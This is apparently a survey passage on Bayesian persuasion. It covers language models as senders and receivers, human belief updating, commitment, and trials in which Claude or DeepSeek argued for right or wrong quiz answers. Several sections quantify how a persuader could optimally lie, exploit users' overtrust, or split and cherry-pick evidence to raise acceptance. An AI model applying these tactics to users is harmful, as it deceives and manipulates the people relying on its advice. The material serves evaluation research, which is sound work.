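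The program imitates commitment by copying into the employer's instructions the parts of the professor's instructions that shape the letters. It also penalises the professor when the employer would do better by ignoring the letter. Models trained to be helpful and honest were slow to learn to withhold information, so another model rates how much each letter conceals. The professor then revises the letter using that rating.

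Li and colleagues first had a model reduce every letter to "recommend" or "do not recommend", which matches the textbook game. In this setting, the sender learned to describe strong students and guilty defendants truthfully every time, as in the optimal strategy. When the receiver read the full text instead, the sender's honesty stayed at the optimum, but overall performance fell slightly.

The harder part of the problem is choosing how often to lie about innocent defendants. In the courtroom example, the best rate is 3/7, or about 43%. A prosecutor who misrepresents 40% of innocent defendants convicts 58% of all defendants, for a sender score of 0.97. One who misrepresents 45% leaves a Bayesian judge's belief in guilt at 0.49 and convicts nobody. A sender whose lying rate is close to the best one may therefore capture nearly all of the value of persuasion if the rate is slightly too low,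 or none of it if the rate is slightly too high.

Li and colleagues also measure *exploitability*, how much each side could still gain by changing its strategy. In the textbook version, it fell to about 0.1 after ten rounds of search, in a game where a single hire or conviction is worth 1. If the calculation holds one side's strategy fixed while the other's changes, low exploitability does not mean that persuasion succeeded. A professor who recommends everybody and an employer who hires nobody would have an exploitability of zero, since neither can gain by changing alone, but the professor would have gained nothing from persuasion. Reporting the hiring rate as a share of the maximum possible, two thirds, would be more informative.

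Removing the commitment step had little effect on how often the sender lied, although in theory a sender who cannot commit gains nothing in these games. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated play takes the place of commitment, because a sender who lies too often loses credibility. They saw something like this when the same receiver played several rounds and remembered them. The sender was honest at first, lied more until the receiver began to retaliate, and then settled on lying fairly rarely.

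They conclude that persuasion may work more like bargaining when the receiver can refuse to listen. *Information Bargaining* (2025) pursues this idea with language models as players, and first checks whether they play well enough to be useful. It compares their play with the theoretical answer in the 62 of its 87 settings where one is known. Only two of the five models tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, came close enough to pass.

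### A persuader that announces its own signal

In an ordinary conversation, nobody describes the sender's policy to the receiver. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the persuader describe it during the conversation. For example, a car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance they will lie about it and a 20% chance they will be honest. A buyer who believes this can work out how much to trust a recommendation.

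In one of their scenarios, Alice wants Bob, a traditional farmer, to try vertical farming. Bob thinks it will succeed with probability 0.8. He gains 1 if it does and loses 5 if it doesn't, so without advice he expects to lose 0.2 and refuses. Suppose Alice always recommends the technique when it will succeed, and recommends it with probability λ when it will fail. Bob accepts her recommendations as long as

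λ ≤ (0.8 × 1) / (0.2 × 5) = 0.8.

At λ = 0.8, Bob accepts 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96% of the time and gains nothing on average. The setup supplied for this scenario has λ = 0.3, so Bob would accept 86% of the time and gain 0.5 on average, compared with 0.8 from perfect information. That gives Alice a sender score of 0.90 and Bob a receiver score of 0.63.

He and colleagues tested two ways of putting this into words, one that shows the calculation and one that makes the same case in everyday language. When both parties knew the prior and the receiver's payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 got the receiver to accept in 98% of cases with the calculation and 83% with everyday language, averaged over five receivers. A plain appeal succeeded in 58% of cases and a more skilful rhetorical one in 56%. Results varied widely between receivers. The plain appeal persuaded Gemma-3-1B, a very small Google model, 98% of the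 time, but a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 only 15% of the time.

The 98% acceptance rate and the theoretical maximum of 96% in the farming example measure different things. The maximum is below 100% because Alice must sometimes say that the technique will fail, or Bob wouldn't trust her when she recommends it. In the experiment, the persuader is told to win acceptance, and the printed scenario doesn't specify whether the technique will succeed. The acceptance rate therefore measures how often receivers follow a recommendation. A Bayesian receiver would always follow the recommendation if they believed the announced policy, but never if they realised that the persuader recommends acceptance in every case.

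Some of the results suggest that receivers weigh their payoffs. He and colleagues multiplied the receiver's possible loss by factors from 0.1 to 3. At half the original loss, Bob would accept without any advice, and the plain appeal succeeded 80% of the time. At the full loss, he would refuse without advice, and the plain appeal succeeded only 15% of the time. The version with the calculation still succeeded 90% of the time at 1.5 times the original loss, but only 31% at three times. In the farming example, a Bayesian would also follow a recommendation at 1.5 times the loss but not at three times, if λ stayed at 0.3. A persuader could have kept its recommendations worth following at three times the loss by lowering λ to 0.26. The everyday version still succeeded 50% of the time at that loss, so some receivers may have accepted offers that they should have refused.

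Another test varied the arithmetic in the sender's messages, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and receiver. Receivers whose instructions explained Bayesian persuasion accepted in 80% of cases when the calculations were correct, 56% when they were incorrect, and 75% when they were irrelevant to the decision. The receivers noticed errors, but acceptance was only five percentage points higher with correct calculations than with irrelevant ones, so much of the effect seems to come from the appearance of calculation.

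The everyday version has a different advantage because it makes receivers underestimate how often the persuader would lie. In a larger set of 9,720 conversations, He and colleagues asked receivers how likely the persuader was to recommend acceptance in the bad state. Receivers who saw the calculation gave almost exactly the announced probability, while those who read everyday language underestimated it by about 0.09. In the farming example, a persuader could then lie 89% of the time to a receiver who believed the rate was 80%. Acceptance would rise to about 98%, above the Bayesian maximum, and Bob would lose 0.09 on average. The vague wording works somewhat like the framing that Dütting and colleagues add to the theory, but it distorts the receiver's view of the sender rather than the receiver's prior.

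He and colleagues acknowledge that a receiver has no firm reason to believe the announced policy. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, acceptance fell from 97% to 33% when the receiver reasoned more deeply about the persuader's motives. It recovered to 57% when the persuader directly addressed the receiver's doubts. In the theory, commitment removes these doubts, but a persuader without commitment can lie about its policy.

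### Do language models update by Bayes' rule?

All these simulations would be easier to interpret if their receivers followed Bayes' rule. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and the direction of their errors varies.

Larger models do better on some tests. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families that had not been trained to follow instructions, and found that the larger and more capable ones changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule. But larger models can also make new errors. *BayesBench* (2026) gave seven open-weight models evidence over many turns. The larger ones were better at inferring the hidden facts behind the evidence, but their predictions of coin flips could move too far towards the extremes.

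*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found overreaction, in reasoning models that chose which experiments to run next. It used a test that doesn't require knowing the correct posterior. In the usual version of this test, a belief of μ has uncertainty μ(1 − μ), and a Bayesian's average squared change in belief must equal the average fall in uncertainty. For the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge's average squared change is

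0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06,

and her uncertainty falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.15, which is also 0.06. A judge who overreacts by Grether's rule with q = 2 ends at 0.7 or 0. Her average squared change is 0.132, while her uncertainty falls by only 0.084. Too much movement for the uncertainty removed is a sign of overreaction. The test does have a blind spot. The judge who moves halfway to the correct posterior passes it after a single message, because her beliefs also average to the prior.

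*AutoDiscovery* (2025), a study of automated scientific discovery, reports a more extreme error. A model with a strong prior in favour of a hypothesis was given 25 facts that supported it and 25 that contradicted it. Its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior, whereas explicitly combining the prior with the evidence gave 0.74. A judge who ignored her prior in this way would have a belief of 0.5 after an empty message, so the prosecutor could get everybody convicted. The ceiling on the conviction rate would therefore be 1, compared with 0.6 for a Bayesian judge.

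Long conversations can produce the opposite error. In the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated roughly as Bayesians at first, but less so as the games went on and their beliefs changed less and less. A receiver's first few turns therefore poorly predict how it will respond to later evidence.

The order of evidence also matters. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, language models act as the court in historical trials from the Old Bailey in London and see the evidence in three rounds, with the strongest evidence for the prosecution either first or last. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted 87% of defendants in one order and 22% in the other. This gap does not violate Bayes' rule, because the model had seen different evidence in each case. But the models also weighed the same evidence differently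 depending on its order, giving less weight to later, weaker evidence that contradicted their first impression. Instructing them to follow Bayes' rule did not eliminate this bias.

The same study suggests that if no model is reliably Bayesian, an evaluator can instead give a receiver a known bias and use the ceiling for that bias. Instructing GPT-5 to move only part of the way to the Bayesian belief reduced its conviction rate after the strongest evidence from 87% to 26%. The larger models followed several such rules reasonably well. Small models did not, but training reduced the average error in Llama-3.1-8B's beliefs from 0.24 to 0.18 on rules with more extreme settings than it had trained on. Small senders trained against a mixture of receivers changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian receivers.

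The question remains open for newer models. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a conversation, but judged that models with suitable tools could already make complex updates. A receiver could, for example, use a program to calculate its posterior. It would still have to estimate how much more likely an argument is if the claim is true than if it is false, and a persuasive writer can influence that estimate.

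### Current models and other persuasion tests

A simulation might still rank senders correctly even if the size of a gain depends on the receiver. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks range from arguing for an opinion to persuading a simulated person to hand over money. None of the scores is divided by a Bayesian maximum.

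Changing the receiver had only a modest effect on the models' rankings. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model on two of the tests, the old and new rankings had correlations of 0.77 and 0.83, where 1 means the same order. Repeating those tests with the original receiver gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.72. The choice of receiver may therefore matter much less for comparing models than for measuring how persuasive any one of them is.

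Changing the task affected the rankings far more. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, and seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests that gave stable results.

Part of the reason is that some models decline to manipulate. In one test, the model has to convince the receiver of a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the error in 64% of its attempts. When it did argue for the error, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A low sender score can therefore come from a model that persuades badly or from one that persuades well but refuses to do so. Reporting both the refusal rate and the score on the attempts where the model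 complied would distinguish the two. This distinction would matter most for the most capable models. Among the five models that ran on their developers' servers, the average correlation between tests was zero.

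## Laboratory experiments on how people update and respond to a persuader

Experimenters can put a person in a situation where Bayes' rule gives a single right answer and measure how far her answer is from it, but they can't assign her an updating rule, as they can try to do with a simulated receiver. Psychologists began running such experiments in the 1960s, using poker chips and urns. Economists have since added a second participant, who chooses what the first one sees and earns money if the first gives a particular answer. In these experiments, students play the prosecutor and the judge for cash.

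### How far people move

Ward Edwards, one of the first psychologists to study the question, gave this example. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. Most people put the probability that this is the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%. The right answer is 97%, because the draw has four more red chips than blue, and each extra red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, for a combined factor of about 30. Under Grether's rule, an answer of 75% corresponds to a q of about 0.32, compared with 1 for a Bayesian.

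*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) starts from Benjamin's 2019 survey of such experiments, which found that people mostly infer too little. The survey also reports average estimates of both of Grether's exponents.

| Experiments | Weight on the evidence (q) | Weight on the prior (p) |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
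| All at once, with pay for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Evidence in sequence, with a new belief after each piece | 0.53 | 0.88 |

People give too little weight to both the evidence and the prior, so their stated beliefs stay too close to 50%. Their choices may be better than their stated beliefs. If a judge convicts at even odds, the weights on the evidence (p) and the prior (q) affect the verdict only through their ratio. With the values for paid participants, the prosecutor could get a conviction rate of at most 0.57, close to the 0.60 possible with a Bayesian judge.

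These averages combine tasks with very different results. After a single draw, the average q is 0.70, or 0.86 when participants are paid for accuracy. It falls as the sample grows, because people respond mainly to the proportion of chips of each colour and much less to their number. Kahneman and Tversky described two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third, and asked how likely it was that a sample came from the first deck. Different groups saw samples with four *a*'s out of six, eight out of twelve, or forty out of sixty. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%, while the right answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. If readers treat research findings the same way, a chatbot gains little by citing sixty studies instead of six when two thirds support its claim in both cases.

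An average q also combines people who respond differently to evidence. In several experiments that presented evidence one piece at a time, between a third and a half of participants did not change their belief after a new piece.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

In the surveyed experiments where people saw one draw from a symmetric pair of urns, the majority colour always made up at least 60% of each urn. Augenblick and colleagues suspected that people would overreact to weaker evidence rather than underreact. They showed 500 people one card from either a green deck, with more spades than diamonds, or a purple deck, with more diamonds than spades. Almost everyone shifted their beliefs towards the deck that the card favoured. On average, they shifted too little when the majority suit made up more than about 60% of a deck, and too much when it made up less. They treated very weak evidence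 as if it were twice as strong.

The proposed explanation is that people can easily tell which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. They therefore adjust their estimate towards some middling strength, which exaggerates weak evidence and understates strong evidence. Let S be the true strength, measured as the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In one version of the model, the average perceived strength is

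k × S^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Suppose β is 0.7 and k is set so that people update correctly on a card from a 60% deck. If they start with a belief of 50%, a card that should raise it to 51% raises it to 52%, and a card that should raise it to 90% raises it to only 79%.

The pattern also appears outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game went on. Fans reacted too much to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and too little to baskets in the fourth quarter, which are strong evidence. Prices in a sports betting market and of S&P 500 index options showed a similar pattern. They moved too much when the outcome was far off, and either less excessively or too little near the end.

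A persuader may be able to exploit this by dividing up the evidence. Suppose ten independent facts of equal strength favour a claim and together justify a belief of 90%. With the illustrative numbers above, a person who sees them combined into one strong finding reaches 79%. If she weighs them one at a time and makes no other mistake, she reaches 93%. But people do make other mistakes, and in nearly all the surveyed experiments that presented evidence piece by piece, they ended with beliefs less extreme than a Bayesian's. The gain from splitting is therefore probably smaller than these numbers suggest, but an evaluator could test it cheaply by giving two groups the same facts in different portions.

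The pattern also makes a poorly informed chatbot riskier for its users, even if it is honest, because people overreact to weak evidence and can end up worse off than if they had received no advice.

### Testing beliefs without knowing the right answer

The correct update can be calculated in an urn experiment, but nobody knows exactly how far an argument about tariffs should move a reader. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses a test that doesn't require knowing the correct update, the same test that the biochemistry study applied to language models. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a belief μ, with the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is μ(1 − μ).

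In their example, someone tosses two fair coins in turn while an observer tracks the probability of getting two heads.

| Tosses | Probability | Observer's belief | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, then either | 1/2 | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 and ends at zero, so it also falls by 3/16, as the test requires. If the observer overreacts and jumps to 0.7 after a first head, her average movement is about 0.28, but uncertainty still falls by 3/16, or about 0.19.

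The test works because, for a change from μ to μ′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

(2μ − 1)(μ − μ′).

A Bayesian's next belief equals her present one on average, so this quantity averages zero for her. It is positive on average if beliefs tend to drift back towards 1/2, as they do when people exaggerate each new piece of evidence or forget what they knew before. Underreacting to evidence, or clinging to the prior, tends to produce too little movement. The test also misses some errors, because the quantity is zero whenever μ is 1/2. A person who always jumped from 1/2 to 3/4 would pass, even though a Bayesian can't expect her belief to rise.

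A single person's record is sometimes enough to reject the hypothesis that they follow Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who starts with a belief of 1/2 and eventually learns the truth has an expected movement of 1/4. Movement can't be negative, so their total movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In large sports betting markets, belief movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal once the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

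An evaluator could use the same test on conversations with a chatbot by asking people for a probability after each turn, without judging the arguments. But the questions must be a fair sample. If an experimenter kept only the pairs of coin tosses that came up heads both times, movement would be 5/16 against a fall in uncertainty of 3/16, and a perfect Bayesian would seem to overreact. The same would happen in a trial where the chatbot argued only for true claims that people doubted.

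### One person, several distortions

The calculation of a ceiling for people who misread evidence assumes that each person has one fixed distortion function, which poorly describes how people behave across tasks. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when they inferred the hidden state but overreacted when they forecast a future outcome that depended on that state.

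Edwards's urns illustrate the difference. After one red chip is drawn and put back, the probability that it came from the mostly red urn is 0.70, and the probability that the next chip from the same urn is red is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A person who answers 0.65 to both questions has underreacted on the first and overreacted on the second. Users could therefore seem stubborn when a chatbot discusses whether a company is well run, and gullible when it discusses next year's profits.

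*Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes the same split. Surveys of economic forecasts mostly find overreaction, especially at long horizons, while inference experiments mostly find underreaction. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes that limited attention and imprecise mental processing cause both. Its model predicts overreaction in complex environments with noisy signals.

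Some differences between people do persist. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others. In the card experiments, people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were less sensitive to the strength of the evidence. It may therefore be possible to predict which of two users will react more strongly to a message, but a q measured with urns can't be carried over to a conversation about vaccines. Researchers have to measure the distortion on the same kind of question, and with evidence of similar strength, as in the persuasion trial.

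### The prosecutor's game with real players

Even a good measurement of updating doesn't show whether people can act as the sender, or whether receivers respond to a persuader as they do to draws from an urn. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested both with 384 students at New York University.

In their game, an urn contains one red ball and two blue ones, and a computer draws one at random, so the prior probability of red is 1/3. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's colour. A receiver who wants to be right guesses red only if she thinks its probability is at least 1/2.

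Before the draw, the sender uses two sliders to set how often each colour of ball will produce the message "red", the message "blue" or no message. The receiver sees these settings. Except in the sessions with full commitment, the sender then learns the colour and can secretly change the settings for it. The degree of commitment is the probability that the original settings produce the message, which is 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session.

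Sessions also differed in whether messages were verifiable. Senders with unverifiable messages could call a blue ball red, while those with verifiable messages could stay silent but could not name the wrong colour. Each student played under one of the six combinations and kept the same role for 25 paid rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. The main analysis uses the last ten rounds, when players had some experience.

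With full commitment and unverifiable messages, the sender's best plan is to say "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. A Bayesian receiver then guesses red two thirds of the time. With verifiable messages, the sender can get the same result by staying silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, and saying "blue" for the other blue ones.

### Information sent and information received

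Fréchette and colleagues measure communication by the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess. The correlation is 1 if the guess always matches the ball and 0 if the two are unrelated. They calculate it in two ways. *Information received* uses the guesses receivers actually made. *Information sent* uses the guesses a Bayesian would have made after seeing the same settings and messages, so receivers' mistakes do not affect it.

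Under the best plan, both correlations should be 0.50. The ball is red with probability 1/3, the guess is red with probability 2/3, and both are red with probability 1/3. The covariance is 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9, and dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, 2/9, gives 0.50.

The receiver may gain nothing even when the correlation is positive. Under the best plan, the correlation is 0.50 but her receiver score is zero, like the judge's.

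| Commitment | Messages | Predicted | Information sent | Information received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Unverifiable | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 80% | Unverifiable | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 100% | Verifiable | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 80% | Verifiable | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

With full commitment and unverifiable messages, senders' choices account for the drop from 0.50 to 0.34, and receivers' mistakes for the further drop to 0.22.

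The same split is possible for a language model. An evaluator can run the model many times on cases with known answers, estimate how often it gives each message in each case, and calculate what a Bayesian would decide after each message. Comparing these decisions with those of real users would separate the information in the model's messages from how much of it people take in. This would be harder than in the laboratory because a model rarely gives the same answer twice, so the evaluator would have to sort its answers into a manageable number of messages.

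### Why senders should reveal more than the theory says

When a Bayesian receiver hears "red" under the theoretical plan, she believes the probability of red is exactly 1/2. Most real receivers seem to switch their guess from blue to red at a personal threshold, and these thresholds differ, so the share who guess red rises gradually as the evidence gets stronger. The sender therefore does better by aiming for a belief somewhat above 1/2, as with a judge whose choices are noisy.

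Fréchette and colleagues estimated how a typical receiver responded to each belief and calculated what each plan would have earned a sender facing her. The best plan has an information-sent correlation of 0.60. By the correlation formula, this means calling about 37% of blue balls red, instead of the textbook 50%, so that a Bayesian who hears "red" believes it with probability 0.57. Revealing everything would have earned the sender less, and revealing nothing less still. Senders therefore do best by being partly informative, as the theory predicts, but the best plan reveals more than the theory's optimum. A language model that aimed for 0.57 with these receivers would persuade them better than one that followed the textbook.

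The students on average revealed much less than 0.60, so their receivers' behaviour can't explain the shortfall. It arose partly because many senders ignored their own commitment. With unverifiable messages and 80% commitment, 46% of the observed strategies were close to the theoretical plan, with an average correlation of 0.51. In another 30%, the sender said "red" for almost every ball, both before and after learning its colour. This is reasonable after seeing a blue ball, but as an announced plan it gives the receiver no information, so she guesses blue.

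Fréchette and colleagues call this *commitment blindness*, which means behaving under commitment as one would without it. It also explains why senders revealed too much when messages were verifiable. A sender who has seen a red ball and can prove it should do so, but one who commits in advance does better to stay silent about red balls, so that her silence about some blue balls is also persuasive. About a third of strategies in the verifiable sessions with 80% commitment disclosed red balls in both stages.

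An aversion to lying would have made senders more informative in the unverifiable sessions, not less, so it can't explain both results. The experiment does not show why some senders are blind to commitment. They may misunderstand it, expect receivers to be gullible, or find the planning stage too complicated.

Simpler experiments give some support to the last explanation. In Nguyen's *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (2017), senders put two red cards and three blue cards into red or blue envelopes while the receiver watched. A computer picked one envelope, and the receiver guessed the card inside. In pilot sessions with six strategies and 16 paid rounds, senders seemed to choose at random. Nguyen then cut the choice to four strategies, ran 80 paid rounds and showed senders each strategy's average earnings. By the end, about 70% chose the best one. Receivers behaved as the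 theory predicts in 91% of rounds.

The best strategy in that game also depends on what receivers do when they are indifferent between guessing red and blue. Putting both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes makes a red envelope appear 80% of the time, but leaves the receiver indifferent. With only one blue card added, a red envelope appears 60% of the time and the receiver has good reason to guess red. This safer strategy works better unless indifferent receivers guess red at least 75% of the time.

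Fréchette and colleagues review two other experiments. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov used a very simple design and found that senders' average strategies were close to those the theory predicts. Senders also extracted more from receivers by choosing information than by offering money. Au and Li let senders pick the receiver's posteriors directly, so nobody had to apply Bayes' rule. They still found departures from the standard theory, which they studied with a model in which people care about reciprocity.

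Untrained students are therefore a weak guide to how well a language model could persuade. A model trained with rewards for successful persuasion gets far more feedback than Nguyen's senders got in 80 rounds, so it may come much closer than they did to the best reply to real receivers.

### How much commitment matters

In the unverifiable sessions with 80% commitment, senders' announced settings revealed much more than their later ones. The average correlation was 0.43 for the announced settings, but fell to 0.02 after senders learned the colour and could change them. In the sessions with 20% commitment, information sent was 0.00, as the theory predicts, and receivers hardly responded to the announced settings.

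Commitment does not have to be complete, though. In theory, a sender in this game gets the full benefit as long as the announced settings apply at least half of the time. With 80% commitment, she announces that she will call 3/8 of blue balls red. Receivers expect her to call every blue ball red in the remaining 20% of cases, so the overall share is

0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 = 0.5,

which is the best share under full commitment. For the prosecutor, whose prior is 0.3, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 4/7, or about 57%.

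When messages are verifiable, commitment reduces the information senders reveal instead of increasing it. A receiver who knows that the sender could prove a ball was red will take silence to mean blue, so a sender without commitment ends up revealing the color. With verifiable messages and 20% commitment, the theory predicts a correlation of 1, and senders reached 0.90. Full commitment lets senders withhold information, and the correlation fell to 0.77. More surprisingly, the correlation under full commitment was only 0.34 when messages were unverifiable, although the theory says that verifiability should make no difference there. Making it hard to misreport seems to help receivers even when senders are bound to their announced plans. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of verifiable messages is probably a requirement to cite sources that users can open and check.

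### Reaching the maximum without commitment

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) separates commitment into three requirements: the receiver knows which investigation the sender chose, the sender discloses every result, and the sender can't fabricate results. Under fairly general conditions, the sender can get as high a payoff with only the third requirement as with full commitment.

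In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and customers buy if they think it is good with probability at least 3/4. A committed seller can sell to at most two thirds of customers, using a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. Suppose instead that the seller tests the product in private and shows only the results it likes. The number of tests it can run is one with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on. The seller uses a stricter test, which passes every good product and only a fifth of the bad ones. It repeats this test as often as it can and shows customers one pass if it gets any.

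A bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time. A pass taken at face value would justify a belief of 5/6 that the product is good, but customers know that the seller may be hiding failures, so their belief rises only to 3/4. Customers who see a pass still buy, and the seller still sells to two thirds of all customers. A chatbot that finds ten studies and cites the most favourable one is in a similar position to the seller, if the study is real and the user can check it.

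The result requires that the seller can always run at least one test, and that customers can respond to unexpected evidence in some way that the seller does not prefer to the planned outcome. It shows only that such an outcome is possible. Customers must also correctly judge how many tests the seller might have run, and if they underestimate this number, they will trust a passing result too much.

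Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find cases where being able to test secretly hurts the sender. In their model, the sender commits to one public test and may then run others privately. Suppose a customer buys nothing if her belief that a product is good is below 1/3, two units if it is from 1/3 to 2/3, and three if it is above 2/3. If her prior is 0.2, the seller's best public test sometimes raises her belief to exactly 1/3, so she buys two. But a seller with a good product could then prove it with another test and sell three. When the seller offers no such proof, the customer's belief falls below 1/3 and she buys nothing.

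This problem arises only if the customer is unsure how many extra tests the seller can run. If she knows the number, the seller can show her that many uninformative tests to prove it is hiding nothing. The problem also disappears when she has a single yes-or-no decision, like the judge's, because once she has said yes the seller has nothing more to gain. Hidden evidence may therefore hurt a persuader more when people decide how much to buy or invest than when they accept or refuse.

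All these results depend on the sender being unable to invent evidence. If a prosecutor without commitment can say anything, he gains nothing, as before. Arieli and Stewart cite models in which a sender who can lie comes close to the maximum by protecting a reputation, but only under some conditions.

### Is a deployed model committed?

A released language model's weights, the numbers set in training, usually stay the same until the next version. Together with the deployer's instructions and the settings for generating text, they determine the probability of each reply to each input. These probabilities are a signal in the theory's sense, and they look like commitment because the model can't change its weights after it receives the facts.

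The prosecutor's gain also requires the judge to know the signal. A shop that secretly chooses its chatbot's instructions is committed to a policy, but customers can't see that policy, so the shop gains no more from rational customers than a prosecutor who can say whatever he likes.

Using the same model for many people can make its policy known. If customers learn from reviews that half of the products a chatbot recommends suit their buyers, they know roughly what its recommendation is worth. An independent tester could find this out faster by running the chatbot on products of known quality, and publish the results. This knowledge goes out of date when the developer updates the model or the shop changes its instructions. Some of the benefit should remain if changes are occasional, since the laboratory game needed only 50% commitment in theory, but customers would have to know how often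 the policy changes.

Customers may also trust a chatbot more than they should, like the simulated receivers who underestimated how often a persuader would lie. If 30% of products are suitable and customers expect the prosecutor's best policy, a chatbot that recommends every product could sell to every customer, while the Bayesian maximum is 60%.

A deployed model may have a low sender score because users justifiably distrust it, which better wording could not overcome, or a high score because their trust is misplaced. To find out how much trust affects the score, an evaluator could measure the model's policy, describe it to a random half of users and leave the others to guess it. If the informed users accept more recommendations than the others, distrust was lowering the score, and if they accept fewer, the others were trusting the model too much.

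## Trials in which language models persuade people

Since 2025, researchers have run large randomised trials in which language models try to change people's answers, opinions or spending. Most report the persuasion uplift as a treatment effect, without dividing it by any maximum. Computing a sender or receiver score also requires a fact that settles who was right, people's beliefs before the conversation, a payoff that depends on their choice, and a record of how they respond both when the model argues for the truth and when it argues against it. One trial, a quiz, comes close to having all of these.

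### A quiz with right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A fifth of them worked alone. The others discussed each question in a chat, half with another participant and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer, and the quiz takers earned money for correct answers. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

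The receiver score here is the change in accuracy divided by 29.8 points, the gap between the solo group's accuracy and perfect accuracy. For the last two rows of the table, I averaged the two directions, which were equally likely to be drawn.

| Persuader | Argued for | Accuracy | Change from solo | Receiver score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% | – | 0 |
| Claude | Right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 | 0.41 |
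| Paid human | Right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 | 0.26 |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 | −0.51 |
| Paid human | Wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 | −0.26 |
| Claude | Either | 68.8% | −1.4 | −0.05 |
| Paid human | Either | 70.2% | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The averages are the figures to compare with the theory, because a signal includes what the sender says in every state. A Bayesian who knew that half of the arguments were deceptive could not expect to do worse with them than alone. The human persuaders did not change average accuracy at all. Claude changed many answers, but its help and harm nearly cancelled out, and average accuracy fell by 1.4 points. That drop could easily be chance, since the solo group's average alone has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

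If people's trust in Claude did not depend on how honest it was, they would gain from it only if it argued for the right answer on more than 55% of questions. The threshold was 68% in a follow-up that used DeepSeek v3 and replaced some of the questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. People answered 75.3% of questions correctly on their own, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The average of the last two is 70.7%, which gives a receiver score of −0.19. People could have avoided this loss by ignoring DeepSeek, so they seem to have trusted it too much.

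Quiz takers learned some caution. Their compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its right answers did not clearly fall. Compliance was 60.5% on questions that came after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, and 72.6% otherwise. Liu and colleagues found no such drop with human persuaders. A longer quiz might therefore have given Claude a better receiver score, simply because people would have followed its bad advice less often.

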